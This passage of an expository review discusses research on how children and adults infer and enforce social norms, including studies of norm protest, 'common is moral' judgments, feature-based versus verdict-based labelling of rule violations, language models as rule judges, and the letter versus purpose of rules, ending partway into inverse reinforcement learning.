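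These kinds of correction also appear at different ages. When a speaker claimed to know where an object was but hadn't seen someone hide it, only older preschoolers reliably rejected the claim. If a single general dislike of error caused every correction, something else would have to explain the delay, perhaps the difficulty of keeping track of what someone else has seen.

Children might also correct Max because they want to help him. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, report that one-year-olds point to show adults where a lost object is, and that two-year-olds care that a person gets help even if someone else provides it. A child who hears Max say he wants to dax may tell him how, out of kindness. This plausibly explains some protests in the die game. It works less well when Max said only "Now I have that" and got the block into the gutter by his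 own method, because he had announced no aim that he was failing to achieve.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules which define a game are not social norms, so studies that use games provide limited evidence about how children learn social norms. Someone who ignores the die isn't daxing, but he isn't behaving badly either. On this reading, "It does not go like this!" could mean "That isn't daxing", which is a judgment about a category, just like "That isn't a dog".

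The objection is a good one for the invented games, but three-year-olds also protest when someone destroys or steals another person's property, and they defend an owner's right to use his own things. A child who protests against a theft is doing more than pointing out that the thief has mislabelled his action.

### Infants

By about their first birthday, infants expect different people to use the same word for an object, but they don't expect them to have the same tastes. They seem to distinguish conventions from preferences. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) asked whether infants also connect conformity with approval.

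In one study, 11-month-olds watched animated stories. In one story, a character knocked two balls together, a second did the same, and the first responded happily. A third character then either knocked the balls together or threw them in the air. Finally, the first two either welcomed the third or made an angry noise and turned away. Infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a conformer or welcomed a nonconformer than when the pair welcomed a conformer or rejected a nonconformer. Pupils widen at surprising events, so the infants had apparently expected the pair to welcome conformers rather than nonconformers.

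The effect was medium to large (*p* = 0.019), but it appeared only in the infants' pupil size. How long they looked at the final scene didn't depend on whether the reaction fitted the behaviour. Köster and Hepach also ran a control in which objects moved by themselves, consistently or inconsistently, before the characters reacted. They found no effect and suggest that infants were not just linking consistency with happy faces. But the control had only one trial of each type and fewer infants, so it could easily have missed an effect.

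Schmidt and Rakoczy have a more basic objection to measures of this kind. Looking times and pupil size show that something has violated an infant's expectation, but she can be equally surprised whether she thought it *would* happen or thought it *should*, so more trials or a better camera wouldn't help. Only what she does about the violation could distinguish the two expectations, and an 11-month-old can't do much about it. Köster and Hepach acknowledge that the infants in their study may have had only a descriptive understanding, though they prefer to call it an implicit understanding of norms.

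Schmidt and Rakoczy are right about this experiment. The infants anticipated how two characters would treat a third, and an anthropologist can do the same for a household whose rules she doesn't consider binding. The result would still matter for how children learn norms, because an infant who connects odd behaviour with angry faces can already use sanctions as evidence of the rules, long before she can say "no".

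### Children in other societies

The children who watched Max in the 2008 and 2011 experiments came from urban day-care centres, and nearly all spoke German as their first language. Adults in different societies vary in how much deviance they tolerate. Heyes gives India and Japan as examples of "tight" cultures, with many strict norms, and the Netherlands and Ukraine as examples of "loose" ones. She also cites ethnographic evidence that people in small-scale societies rarely punish someone at a loss or risk to themselves unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. This is compatible with the experiments, because children lose nothing by telling off a puppet. But it makes a three-year-old's readiness to protest weak evidence of whether they will take risks to enforce a norm as an adult.

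The evidence on when children in different societies begin to diverge is better for sharing than for enforcement. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), differences between societies in children's generosity start to grow at around seven to ten. German children of six to nine also shared more when researchers reminded them of what they *ought* to share than when researchers reminded them to share as they wished, so at that age they knew of a norm they didn't always follow. If enforcement developed in the same way, young children everywhere would protest at similar rates and become more or less strict later, as they learned how strict their neighbours were. Enforcement may develop differently, though, because a child who shares gives something up and a child who protests usually doesn't.

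### Three explanations of the same protest

If norms are ordinary categories, children should object to a wrongly performed action much as they object to a wrongly named animal. Children do correct false statements, and some of their protests can naturally be understood as "That isn't daxing." But when words and an action don't match, three-year-olds also know whether to correct the speaker or the actor, which they couldn't work out from the category alone. It is also unclear why a child who had only learned to classify actions would care when one person takes another's property.

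If children find rules by general-purpose inference, their protests should depend on how good the evidence for a rule is. This account fits the effects of confidence, accidents and dissent better than either rival does, but it has more trouble with the effects of teaching. In the calculation about the unmentioned sofa, the child learned so much because she assumed that her parent was trying to be informative. An adult who addresses a child by name should likewise be more informative than one who ignores her, yet being addressed by name made no difference. The snail shell is also a problem, because the children's inference depended almost entirely on their expectation that there was a rule, and the account is incomplete without an explanation of how they acquired that expectation by the age of three. Constant instruction from adults about how to hold a spoon or put on a coat could have taught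 them that there is a right way to do most things, but none of these experiments recorded what the children had heard at home.

If people have machinery specific to norms, bystanders should enforce norms early and without being taught to, and these studies found roughly that. Chimpanzees in a controlled experiment, by contrast, retaliated against an ape who stole their own food but not against one who stole from another ape. But a readiness to correct others could be unique to humans without being specific to norms. Two-year-olds correct false statements, and children who correct Max about a pencil also tend to correct him about a game.

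Researchers could separate the three views by testing whether the same children protest against a broken rule, a false statement and a clumsy method, and recording how often adults at home correct each. If children who had heard more corrections about rules protested more when rules were broken, general learning would be the better explanation. If children began protesting against broken rules at the same age however rarely adults had mentioned rules, but the age at which they began correcting facts and methods depended on how often adults did so, the case for an inherited mechanism would be much stronger.

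## How people move from what is common to what is right

Three-year-olds will infer a norm after watching one stranger push a snail shell along with a piece of wood. Outside the laboratory, children mostly see many people do the same things day after day, which shows them the descriptive norm. Unless somebody tells them what the group approves of, they have to infer it, and they could use frequency as evidence.

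### Children and what groups do

In *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Roberts, Gelman and Ho tested whether children think members of a group should do what the group usually does. They used two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who typically played with different toys. The researchers then introduced individuals who conformed and others who didn't, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad when an individual didn't behave like the rest of the group. The tendency weakened with age, and adults did not share it.

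Children also judge animals this way. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, 747 people, including children aged four to nine, evaluated members of invented animal species and social groups. The children said it was wrong for a member of either to behave unusually for its kind. Heyes reports that some nativists, who hold that people have machinery specific to norms, propose an inherited bias towards adopting the most common local practice, which operates only when people learn from each other. Such a bias wouldn't explain why a child disapproves of an unusual animal. The category view explains it more easily, because the expectation comes with the category. But the children may have meant less by "wrong" than an adult would, perhaps only that animals of that kind don't behave that way.

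Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, tried to set frequency against approval. Forty-four three-year-olds watched videos of five adults getting a toy out of a container. The first four adults used a slow method with unnecessary steps, and the fifth used a quicker one. The four then praised the fifth adult ("Yes, that's a great way to do it!"), expressed disapproval, or didn't react. In a control condition, three adults each used the slow method once and another adult used the quick one three times. Each child saw three different containers and had a turn with each:

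| Group's reaction to the quick method | Containers (out of 3) on which children tried the group's method first |
|---|---|
| Praise | 2.91 |
| Disapproval | 2.81 |
| None | 2.45 |
| None, with equal numbers of demonstrations | 2.18 |

The first three rows did not differ significantly. Across all four conditions, children used the group's method at some point on an average of 2.75 containers and the quick method on 0.55, a very large difference (*d* = 3.66).

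The experiment shows that three-year-olds copy what most people do, but it doesn't show that they ignore approval. The group never criticised its own method, and praising the quick method doesn't imply that the slow one is wrong. When the group disapproved of the quick method, its words matched its actions. Turner and colleagues also measured only what the children did, and they acknowledge that the children may have thought well of the quick method without using it. A child faces a sharper conflict when adults condemn something they do themselves, as many do with littering.

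### A new neighbourhood

Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, came closer to testing that conflict. They asked 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area how many people in their neighbourhood would do each of five things, such as recycling, littering or keeping a neighbour's misdelivered package. The children also said how acceptable each was, and divided 13 quarters between themselves and an anonymous child who lived nearby.

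The children then saw a slideshow about "Neighborhood X". Half saw residents post a letter that someone had dropped, put library books back and take only one sweet, as a sign asked. The other half saw the same people walk past the letter, rip pages out of a book and take a handful of sweets. Afterwards all the children answered the same questions about Neighborhood X and divided another 13 quarters with a child there.

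Children who saw the bad behaviour thought about half the residents would do the antisocial things on the list and only a minority would do the helpful ones. They drew similar conclusions about the three behaviours that the slideshow had not covered. They also gave a median of five quarters, compared with six in the other group, and their odds of giving fewer quarters were 3.42 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 7.15). The difference between how children thought people behaved in their own neighbourhood and in the new one accounted for 17% of the variation in how much their giving changed. But when the researchers later asked for help with an encryption task, the slideshow made no detectable difference to how much the children did.

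The children's own views of what was acceptable did not change either. They seem to have learned that littering is common in Neighborhood X, but not concluded that it is fine. However, nearly all of them had given the most prosocial answers from the start, so the measure could detect only fairly large changes. The question was also about littering in general, not littering in Neighborhood X. Nobody asked the children what the residents approved of, so they may have thought the residents saw nothing wrong with littering, or that the residents knew it was wrong and did it anyway. Schroeder and colleagues add that the children may have given less because they saw the other child as an outsider, or because they wanted to punish someone they expected to behave badly.

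In *Descriptive norms influence children’s injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026) asked 234 American children aged six to nine directly about injunctive norms. They told the children that various behaviours were common or uncommon. On average, hearing that a behaviour was common influenced the children's ratings more than hearing that it was uncommon, except for personal preferences. But when children rated a behaviour both before and after hearing how common it was, they didn't consistently change their ratings. Some may have wanted to stand by an opinion they had just given.

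### Adults

Adults didn't mind which toys a Hibble played with, but they still draw conclusions about what is right from how common a behaviour is. In 2015, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used the implicit association test, which measures how closely people connect two ideas by how quickly they sort words, and found a strong association between "common" and "moral". In further experiments, participants who learned that a behaviour was common tended to infer that people ought to do it, and those who learned that people ought to do something tended to infer that it was common. Both inferences are reasonable if approval makes people more likely to act. But participants also tended to make mistakes when recalling what they had learned, confusing what people do with what they ought to do.

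*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common altruistic and selfish acts were in a simulated social interaction. People judged both kinds of act to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. Punishing selfishness less when it is common is easy to defend, because it seems unfair to single out one person for what everyone is doing, and anyone who cooperates alone is likely to lose by it. It is harder to see why selfishness should become more moral as it spreads.

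Lindstrom and colleagues also simulated populations of people who judge this way. The resulting norms were stable but could change suddenly. This makes sense because an act that people approve of stays common, and they keep approving of it because it is common. Once enough people do something else, the same process favours the new behaviour.

Surveys show a similar link outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses ratings of eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes, from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent tended to find it more justified. Causation may partly run the other way, since people who cheat on their taxes have a motive to believe that tax cheating is common.

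The effect of frequency also depends on the behaviour. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which a total of 2,671 adults read short scenarios. These involved conventions (such as talking in a library), fairness (cheating on a test), harm (stealing a colleague's lunch) or preferences (wearing socks with sandals). The researchers told participants that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scenario engaged in the behaviour. In five of the studies, participants rated each behaviour before and after getting this information, with a trivia quiz in between.

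Participants rated a behaviour as more approved and more moral after learning that it was common, and less so after learning that it was uncommon. Their beliefs about what other people consider moral changed more than their own moral judgments did. Learning that a behaviour was common had a larger effect than learning that it was uncommon. But three of the studies used only behaviours that people tend to view badly, and low ratings have more room to rise than to fall.

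Frequency had a larger effect on judgments about fairness and convention than on judgments about harm and preferences. Deutchman and colleagues had predicted this from Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow social norms only if others follow them and expect the same, but follow moral norms regardless. Different starting beliefs could also explain the smaller effect for harm. Suppose the 80% figure is ten times as likely if people approve of the behaviour as if they disapprove. Someone who starts out thinking approval is as likely as disapproval will end up 91% sure of approval. If she starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an office approves of stealing lunches, the same evidence raises the probability to only 1%.

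### Explaining what is usual

People may also treat the usual as right because of how they explain it. *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences* (Tworek and Cimpian, 2016) uses the example of roses on Valentine's Day. When people wonder why everyone gives roses, they first think that roses are beautiful. Explaining the custom by what roses are like makes it seem obvious that people should give them. Tworek and Cimpian say the real reason has more to do with commerce: as the holiday grew, businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from places with milder Februaries. If that is why roses are popular, the custom could easily have involved another flower.

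In one study, 122 adults read passages about ordinary American habits, such as eating pizza, and rated whether things should be that way. Those who generally preferred explanations based on a thing's own features gave higher ratings (*r* = 0.30), even after the researchers controlled for education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world. Among 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation was 0.45.

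Two experiments tested whether explanations cause the difference:

- 267 adults filled in a questionnaire that either attributed customs to history and marketing or described similar customs without explaining them. Those who had seen the historical explanations then gave average ratings of 5.45 out of 9 for whether American habits were as they should be, compared with 5.78 for the others (*d* = 0.27).
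- 48 children aged four to seven heard explanations for six familiar facts. For example, brides wear white either because white is really bright or because an important queen once did and everyone copied her. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children's belief that things should be this way averaged 0.74 after the first kind of explanation and 0.66 after the historical kind (*d* = 0.36).

Explanations therefore have a small effect. The pizza question is also a weak test of norms, because someone may think it is good that people eat pizza without thinking anyone ought to.

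It is reasonable to consider why something is common when judging whether it is right. The popularity of roses as gifts is evidence in favour of giving them if people choose them because they make good presents, but not if they are popular only because they are easy to ship.

### When frequency is good evidence

Suppose a visitor wants to know whether the residents of a town mind if people cycle through the park. Let *a* be the share of cyclists who would ride through if the residents approved, and *d* the share who would do so if they disapproved. If the cyclists decide independently and the visitor sees *k* out of *n* ride through, she should multiply her odds that the residents approve by

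(*a*/*d*)^*k* × ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *d*))^(*n* − *k*).

Suppose she initially thinks approval and disapproval are equally likely, then sees four out of five people ride through the park. In one town, residents shout at people who do things they disapprove of. In another, residents who disapprove keep quiet, and the route around the park is long.

| | Residents shout | Residents keep quiet and the way round is long |
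|---|---|---|
| Share who would ride through if residents approved (*a*) | 80% | 80% |
| Share who would ride through if residents disapproved (*d*) | 10% | 70% |
| Factor by which her odds of approval rise | 910 | 1.14 |
| Probability that residents approve | 99.9% | 53% |

The cyclists do the same thing in both towns, but it is far weaker evidence of approval in the quiet town. There, the visitor would have to watch about 85 cyclists, with four in five riding through, to be 90% sure that people approve. This assumes she knows that 70% would ride through even if people disapproved. If she doesn't know how tempting the short cut is, she can't tell approval from temptation however many cyclists she watches. A program that infers people's goals from their behaviour has the same difficulty.

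The 70% figure is invented, but people do often break norms when it is convenient and nobody objects. Many drivers did so in the littered garage that Cialdini and colleagues studied.

Reactions can be much better evidence than frequency. Suppose that in the first town, residents who disapprove shout at nine out of ten offenders. If one cyclist rides through and nobody shouts, the visitor's odds that residents approve rise by a factor of 80, which is eight for the riding times ten for the silence. In the quiet town, the silence would not change her odds.

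The children who watched people litter in Neighborhood X never saw anyone object. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which adults who thought their neighbours behaved antisocially also expected those neighbours to punish less. A child who likewise expected less punishment in Neighborhood X would have good reason to predict more littering there, but little reason to think the residents approved of it.

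Rarity is also often weak evidence of disapproval. Few people give sweaters on Valentine's Day, mostly because it doesn't occur to them. Suppose 5% of people would give one if others approved and 1% would if others disapproved. Seeing five people give something else then lowers the probability of approval only from 50% to 45%. The children who thought it was bad for a Hibble to play with the Glerks' toys drew a much stronger conclusion than this reasoning supports. As people get older, they may still use frequency as evidence but learn which habits anyone cares about. That would explain why adults don't object to a Hibble playing with the toys but do change their judgments of fairness when they learn what is common.

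### Two judgments and a link between them

If judgments about norms are labels, as the category view holds, then a child who expects half of Neighborhood X to behave badly but still thinks bad behaviour is wrong needs two labels, one for what people do and one for what they ought to do. Adults may need a third label for what other people think is right, because how common a behaviour is changes adults' beliefs about other people's morals more than it changes their own moral views.

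A defender of the category view can easily add these labels, but also has to explain why information about one label changes another. One plausible answer is that learners come to associate what is common with what people approve of, because the two usually coincide. This would explain why people sort "common" and "moral" together quickly and confuse the two kinds of norm in memory. It might also explain why the children disapproved of unusual animals.

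The result about brides is harder to explain by association. In both cases the children heard that brides wear white, but a different reason for the custom was enough to weaken their belief that brides should wear white. A learner who treats frequency as evidence would respond this way, because the story about the queen explains the custom without implying that white is the right colour. But the children who heard that story still averaged 0.66 on the scale, so much of their belief may have rested on association, or on reasons the story didn't address.

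## Whether judging a violation is the same as detecting its features

When a school writes down a ban on sugary meals, nobody has to infer the rule from what other people do. Anyone who knows about the ban and can recognise a sugary meal would seem to have all they need to spot a violation. Some engineers build automated systems on this assumption, training a classifier to detect whatever a rule prohibits and treating every detection as a violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge violations this way.

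They invented four codes, each of which prohibits three features. An item breaks the code if it has any one of them:

| Code | Prohibited features |
|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
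| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. Two groups of workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled them, with 20 workers per item in each group. The feature group never saw the code. They answered a yes-or-no question about each of the three features, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. The verdict group read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it, then gave their reasons by marking which features were present.

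If people judge violations by checking for features, the two groups' labels should differ only by chance. But the feature group's answers produced more violations under every code. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The average absolute difference was about 20 points for meals and dogs and 10 for clothing and comments. These absolute figures overstate the disagreement because, with only 20 workers in each group, the labels for an evenly split item would differ by about 13 points on average through chance alone.

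The researchers also compared the groups item by item. They found a significant difference for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments, which is no more than a test with a 5% error rate would find by chance. Differences were usually more common on contentious items, meaning those that divided the feature group. They appeared in 63% of contentious meals.

The verdict group also had more context. Only they knew that the dress code was for an office or school, where a skirt that is fine for a night out may be too short. A third group therefore answered the feature questions after reading, for example, that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from the verdict group's. Adding context made no significant difference to the feature answers for meals and dogs. For comments, the share of items on which the groups differed rose from about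 4% to 10% when context was added.

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdict group's judgments of new items. Classifiers trained on the feature group's labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20–40% noise to the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching to the verdict group's labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger classifier. Systems such as Delphi, which learn from people's verdicts on whole situations, avoid this problem.

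These comparisons treat the verdict group as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to automate the judgments people actually make. But which labels are better depends on why the groups disagreed. If the verdict group missed violations through carelessness, a model trained on the feature group's labels may apply the code better than the verdict group did.

### Three answers joined by "or"

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the feature group's answers. Suppose a meal has none of the prohibited features, but workers wrongly say yes to each of the three questions 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability of at least one yes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A worker who judges the meal as a whole, with the same error rate, flags it 10% of the time. This 17-point difference is as large as the one for meals and dogs, even though the workers in the example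 are equally accurate and lenient.

The answers about individual features partly address this objection. The verdict group reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the feature group did. These answers weren't combined with "or", so combining answers can't fully explain the difference between the groups.

But the verdict group marked features as reasons for a judgment they had just made. A worker who had passed a meal might leave "fried food" unmarked to avoid contradicting himself, and one who had rejected it for its sugar might not check the vegetables. Either habit would lower the counts even if both groups saw the meals the same way. Research on trials has similarly found that people adjust their view of the facts to fit the verdict they are moving towards.

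Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that this happened, partly because they compared different people rather than the same people before and after a verdict. But a comparison between groups can't show whether one group adjusted its answers. Their stronger evidence is a check on some of the items, in which workers who marked the features first found about as many violations as those who gave the verdict first. So the order of the questions probably didn't cause the leniency, though workers who marked features first still knew what their answers would imply. A code with only one prohibited feature would be a cleaner test, because there would be no answers to combine.

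### The cost of a false accusation

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the building's code may harm its owner, whereas wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it.

Let *p* be a worker's probability that an item has a prohibited feature, C_FP the cost of a false accusation (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of missing a violation (a false negative). By the same calculation as for the child who was unsure whether she could sit in a chair, the worker should flag the item when

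*p* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

| Cost of a false accusation, compared with a missed violation | Flag the item if *p* is above | Verdict when *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | Violation |
| Three times as high | 0.75 | No violation |
| Ten times as high | 0.91 | No violation |

A worker who thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a dog is large can therefore sensibly say that it is large and that it doesn't break a rule against large dogs. The child was too strict with herself because one kind of error was worse than the other. Here, such an imbalance would make workers lenient with others.

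This would explain why the groups disagreed most about contentious items, but so would nearly any explanation, because the groups have little room to differ on an item that everyone labels the same way. The differences between the codes are harder to explain. Finding a violation in a comment or an outfit accuses its author or wearer, while finding one in a school meal accuses nobody in particular. If workers were worried about harming people, the gap should have been larger for comments and clothing than for meals, but it was much smaller. Meals may simply have been harder to judge, since sugar is often invisible in a photograph. A more direct test would keep the dogs and the code the same but tell some workers that the penalty was a warning and others that it was eviction.

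People may not think that false accusations are worse. The ten-to-one ratio in the table comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that in surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, 63% rated convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one as equally harmful. On that view the threshold would be 0.5 even in a criminal trial. These attitudes seem to affect verdicts, since mock jurors who rated the errors as equally bad, or wrongful acquittal as worse, were more likely to convict. So unequal concern about the two errors is a plausible explanation for some people, but it is doubtful that the average worker was three times as worried about wrongly accusing a dog's owner as about missing a large dog.

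Even if the explanation is right, judging a violation is still classification. The two groups would have the same beliefs about the dog but use different thresholds, as two spam filters might. One could test this by training a model on the feature group's answers and then raising its threshold. If a single threshold for each code reproduced most of the verdict group's judgments, the explanation would look much stronger. Otherwise, the verdict group must have been responding to something that the feature questions left out.

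### Guidelines for annotators

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, draw a different distinction. "Descriptive" annotation collects annotators' own opinions, while "prescriptive" annotation asks them to apply one standard that somebody else has written. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

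| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made people agree, but asking about "criteria" alone did not. Balagopalan and colleagues would call all three questions descriptive, because the questions are about what a post is like rather than whether it breaks a rule. An annotator can follow a company's definition of hate speech precisely without deciding whether to remove anything.

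The two experiments are still related. "High sugar content" and "large" are vague, so the workers had to supply their own standards, as did the people given only a short definition of hate speech. If the school had set a limit in grams and printed the amount beside each photograph, carelessness and caution would both have had less effect, and the gap should have shrunk. There is some evidence that detail has this effect on machines. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that models that process both text and images flag fewer posts when given a more detailed policy, which brings them closer to human annotators.

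It would also help to know which part of a code a worker had in mind. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline applies to each item along with its label, since most datasets lose this information.

### Language models as judges

No published replication seems to give people the same feature and verdict questions about new items. The closest parallel uses language models. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether AI assistants' replies broke any of 57 rules, which they had simplified from those OpenAI publishes for its own models. Each model judged the rules one at a time, in separate requests, and also all at once.

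The models were more lenient when they saw all 57 rules together. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the full set. The overall verdict conflicted with the verdicts on individual rules in roughly 10–30% of cases when there were only two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57.

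Combining answers with "or" would produce a pattern like this. If a model wrongly found a violation of each rule 1% of the time, 57 independent judgments would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of cases. But Liao and colleagues also compared the models' judgments of each rule. Depending on the model, judgments differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and nearly all of the changes were towards leniency. The models had to report on every rule before giving an overall verdict, so they weren't picking reasons for a verdict they had already reported.

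Both of Liao and colleagues' questions were about violations, so a switch from facts to norms can't explain the models' leniency. The models were more lenient because they considered many requirements together. Balagopalan and colleagues' workers may have been affected in the same way, since the feature group answered separate questions while the verdict group began with the code as a whole. Three features are far fewer than 57 rules, and people may overlook things for different reasons than models do. Still, the parallel is another reason to doubt that the gap between the two groups of workers comes entirely from the difference between describing and accusing.

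Other researchers have compared language models with people who judged the same cases, and the models do not reliably share people's leniency:

- In *PROBE* (2026), a model that checked whether AI agents had followed their policies found violations in 77% of 207 cases. The two human annotators found them in 20%.
- In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models and several people judged whether answers fitted a country's documented norms. When a model and a person disagreed, the model was the stricter one about 86% of the time.
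- In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. ChatGPT did the opposite.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

In all these cases a judge might be unsure whether the prohibited feature was present. A guide dog in a restaurant that bans dogs raises a different problem, because everyone can see that it is a dog.

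Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 people about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking, to stop customers from being a nuisance to each other. Participants then read about things that later customers brought in. They rated whether each was a dog and whether it bothered other customers, on scales from 1 ("clearly not") to 7 ("clearly yes"), and said whether the customer had broken the rule:

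| What the customer brought | "Was a dog" | "Bothered other customers" | Said the customer broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 6.31 | 4.94 | 96% |
| Quiet dog | 6.10 | 2.58 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.45 | 2.52 | 48% |
| Taxidermied dog | 4.99 | 3.09 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.34 | 4.62 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.71 | 3.84 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.40 | 2.18 | 7% |

The guide dog got the highest rating for being a dog, yet only about half the participants thought its owner had broken the rule. The harm of a false accusation can't explain this, because when the judge is practically certain that the feature is present, *p* exceeds even Blackstone's threshold. The purpose of the rule doesn't fully explain it either, because the quiet dog bothered customers no more than the guide dog did. Participants were probably also influenced by the owner's need for the dog, or by knowing that guide dogs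 are often allowed where pets are not.

The result also complicates Nichols and Mallon's finding that people distinguish breaking a rule from doing wrong all things considered. If participants had made that distinction here, nearly all of them could have said that the blind customer broke the rule but did nothing wrong.

In a second experiment, Struchiner and colleagues used four other rules, including a ban on shoes that was meant to keep a house clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the letter of this rule but not its purpose, while someone who walks in with muddy bare feet does the reverse. The estimated probability that participants would see a violation was 62% when only the letter was broken and 22% when only the purpose was broken. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, likewise found that people can hold someone culpable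 who has not broken the letter of a law. A detector for shoes would miss the cases where people see a violation in muddy bare feet, and it would flag brand-new shoes even when people see no violation.

How much weight people give a rule's letter over its purpose also depends on what else researchers ask them. When 364 people judged similar cases, those who were also asked whether the person was morally to blame agreed more that breaking the letter broke the rule (4.58 on a seven-point scale) than that defeating the purpose did (3.45). Among those not asked about blame, the ratings were almost the same (3.46 and 3.54). Struchiner and colleagues think that people who can express blame separately interpret "broke the rule" more narrowly. The verdict group in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment also answered other questions on the same screen, which may have affected how they interpreted "violation".

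A defender of the category view can reply that "violation" is still a category, whose features include a rule's purpose and perhaps a person's needs. Language models seem able to learn such a category. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave 115 people and four models cases in which someone broke a rule's letter, its purpose, both or neither. Some of the cases were new, so the models could not have memorised people's answers to them. Both letter and purpose influenced the judgments of the people and of every model. People gave the letter slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

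So a general learner can do much more than detect the features a rule names, if it has learned from enough human writing about rules. This supports the category view's account of how people might *learn* to judge violations. It also means that they must learn a different category from the one the rule mentions. Someone who already knows what a dog is still has to learn when a dog counts as a violation.

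Whether an act counts as a violation can depend on who else is judging it. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) found that people in 15 countries mostly followed a rule's letter over its spirit, though how strongly varied by country. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* describes one of the cases, a law against driving with any trace of alcohol on one's breath. A driver who has used mouthwash breaks only the letter of this law, while one who has taken ecstasy defeats only its purpose. People kept closer to the literal meaning when they had an incentive to give the same verdict as another player but couldn't communicate. The researchers explain that people may disagree about a law's purpose, but its wording gives them an obvious point of agreement. The verdict on the mouthwash driver can therefore change even though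 nothing about the driver has, and a classifier could predict this only if its description of the case included the other judge.

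## Why inferring goals from behaviour does not settle what people ought to do

Balagopalan and colleagues trained their classifiers on labels from people who had read a code and said which items broke it. Most everyday conduct has no such labels. A company that wants its cars to fit in with traffic may have millions of hours of recorded driving and no record of what anyone thought of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a standard method for inferring from such data what the drivers wanted, so that a car can pursue the same goals.

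### From behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from somebody's actions to a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The program is given the possible states (such as a car's position and speed), the actions available in each state, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. It then searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible.

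*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two motives for inferring a reward from behaviour, both taken from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. One is to model how people and animals learn, and the other is to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. A reward is often a much shorter description of a task than a list of what to do in every state. It also carries over to new situations. A reward for arriving soon without hitting anything lets a car plan a route on an unfamiliar street, where a car that has only copied drivers' turns on another street has nothing to copy.

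People don't always take the best action, so most IRL methods assume that they choose it more often than the alternatives:

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)).

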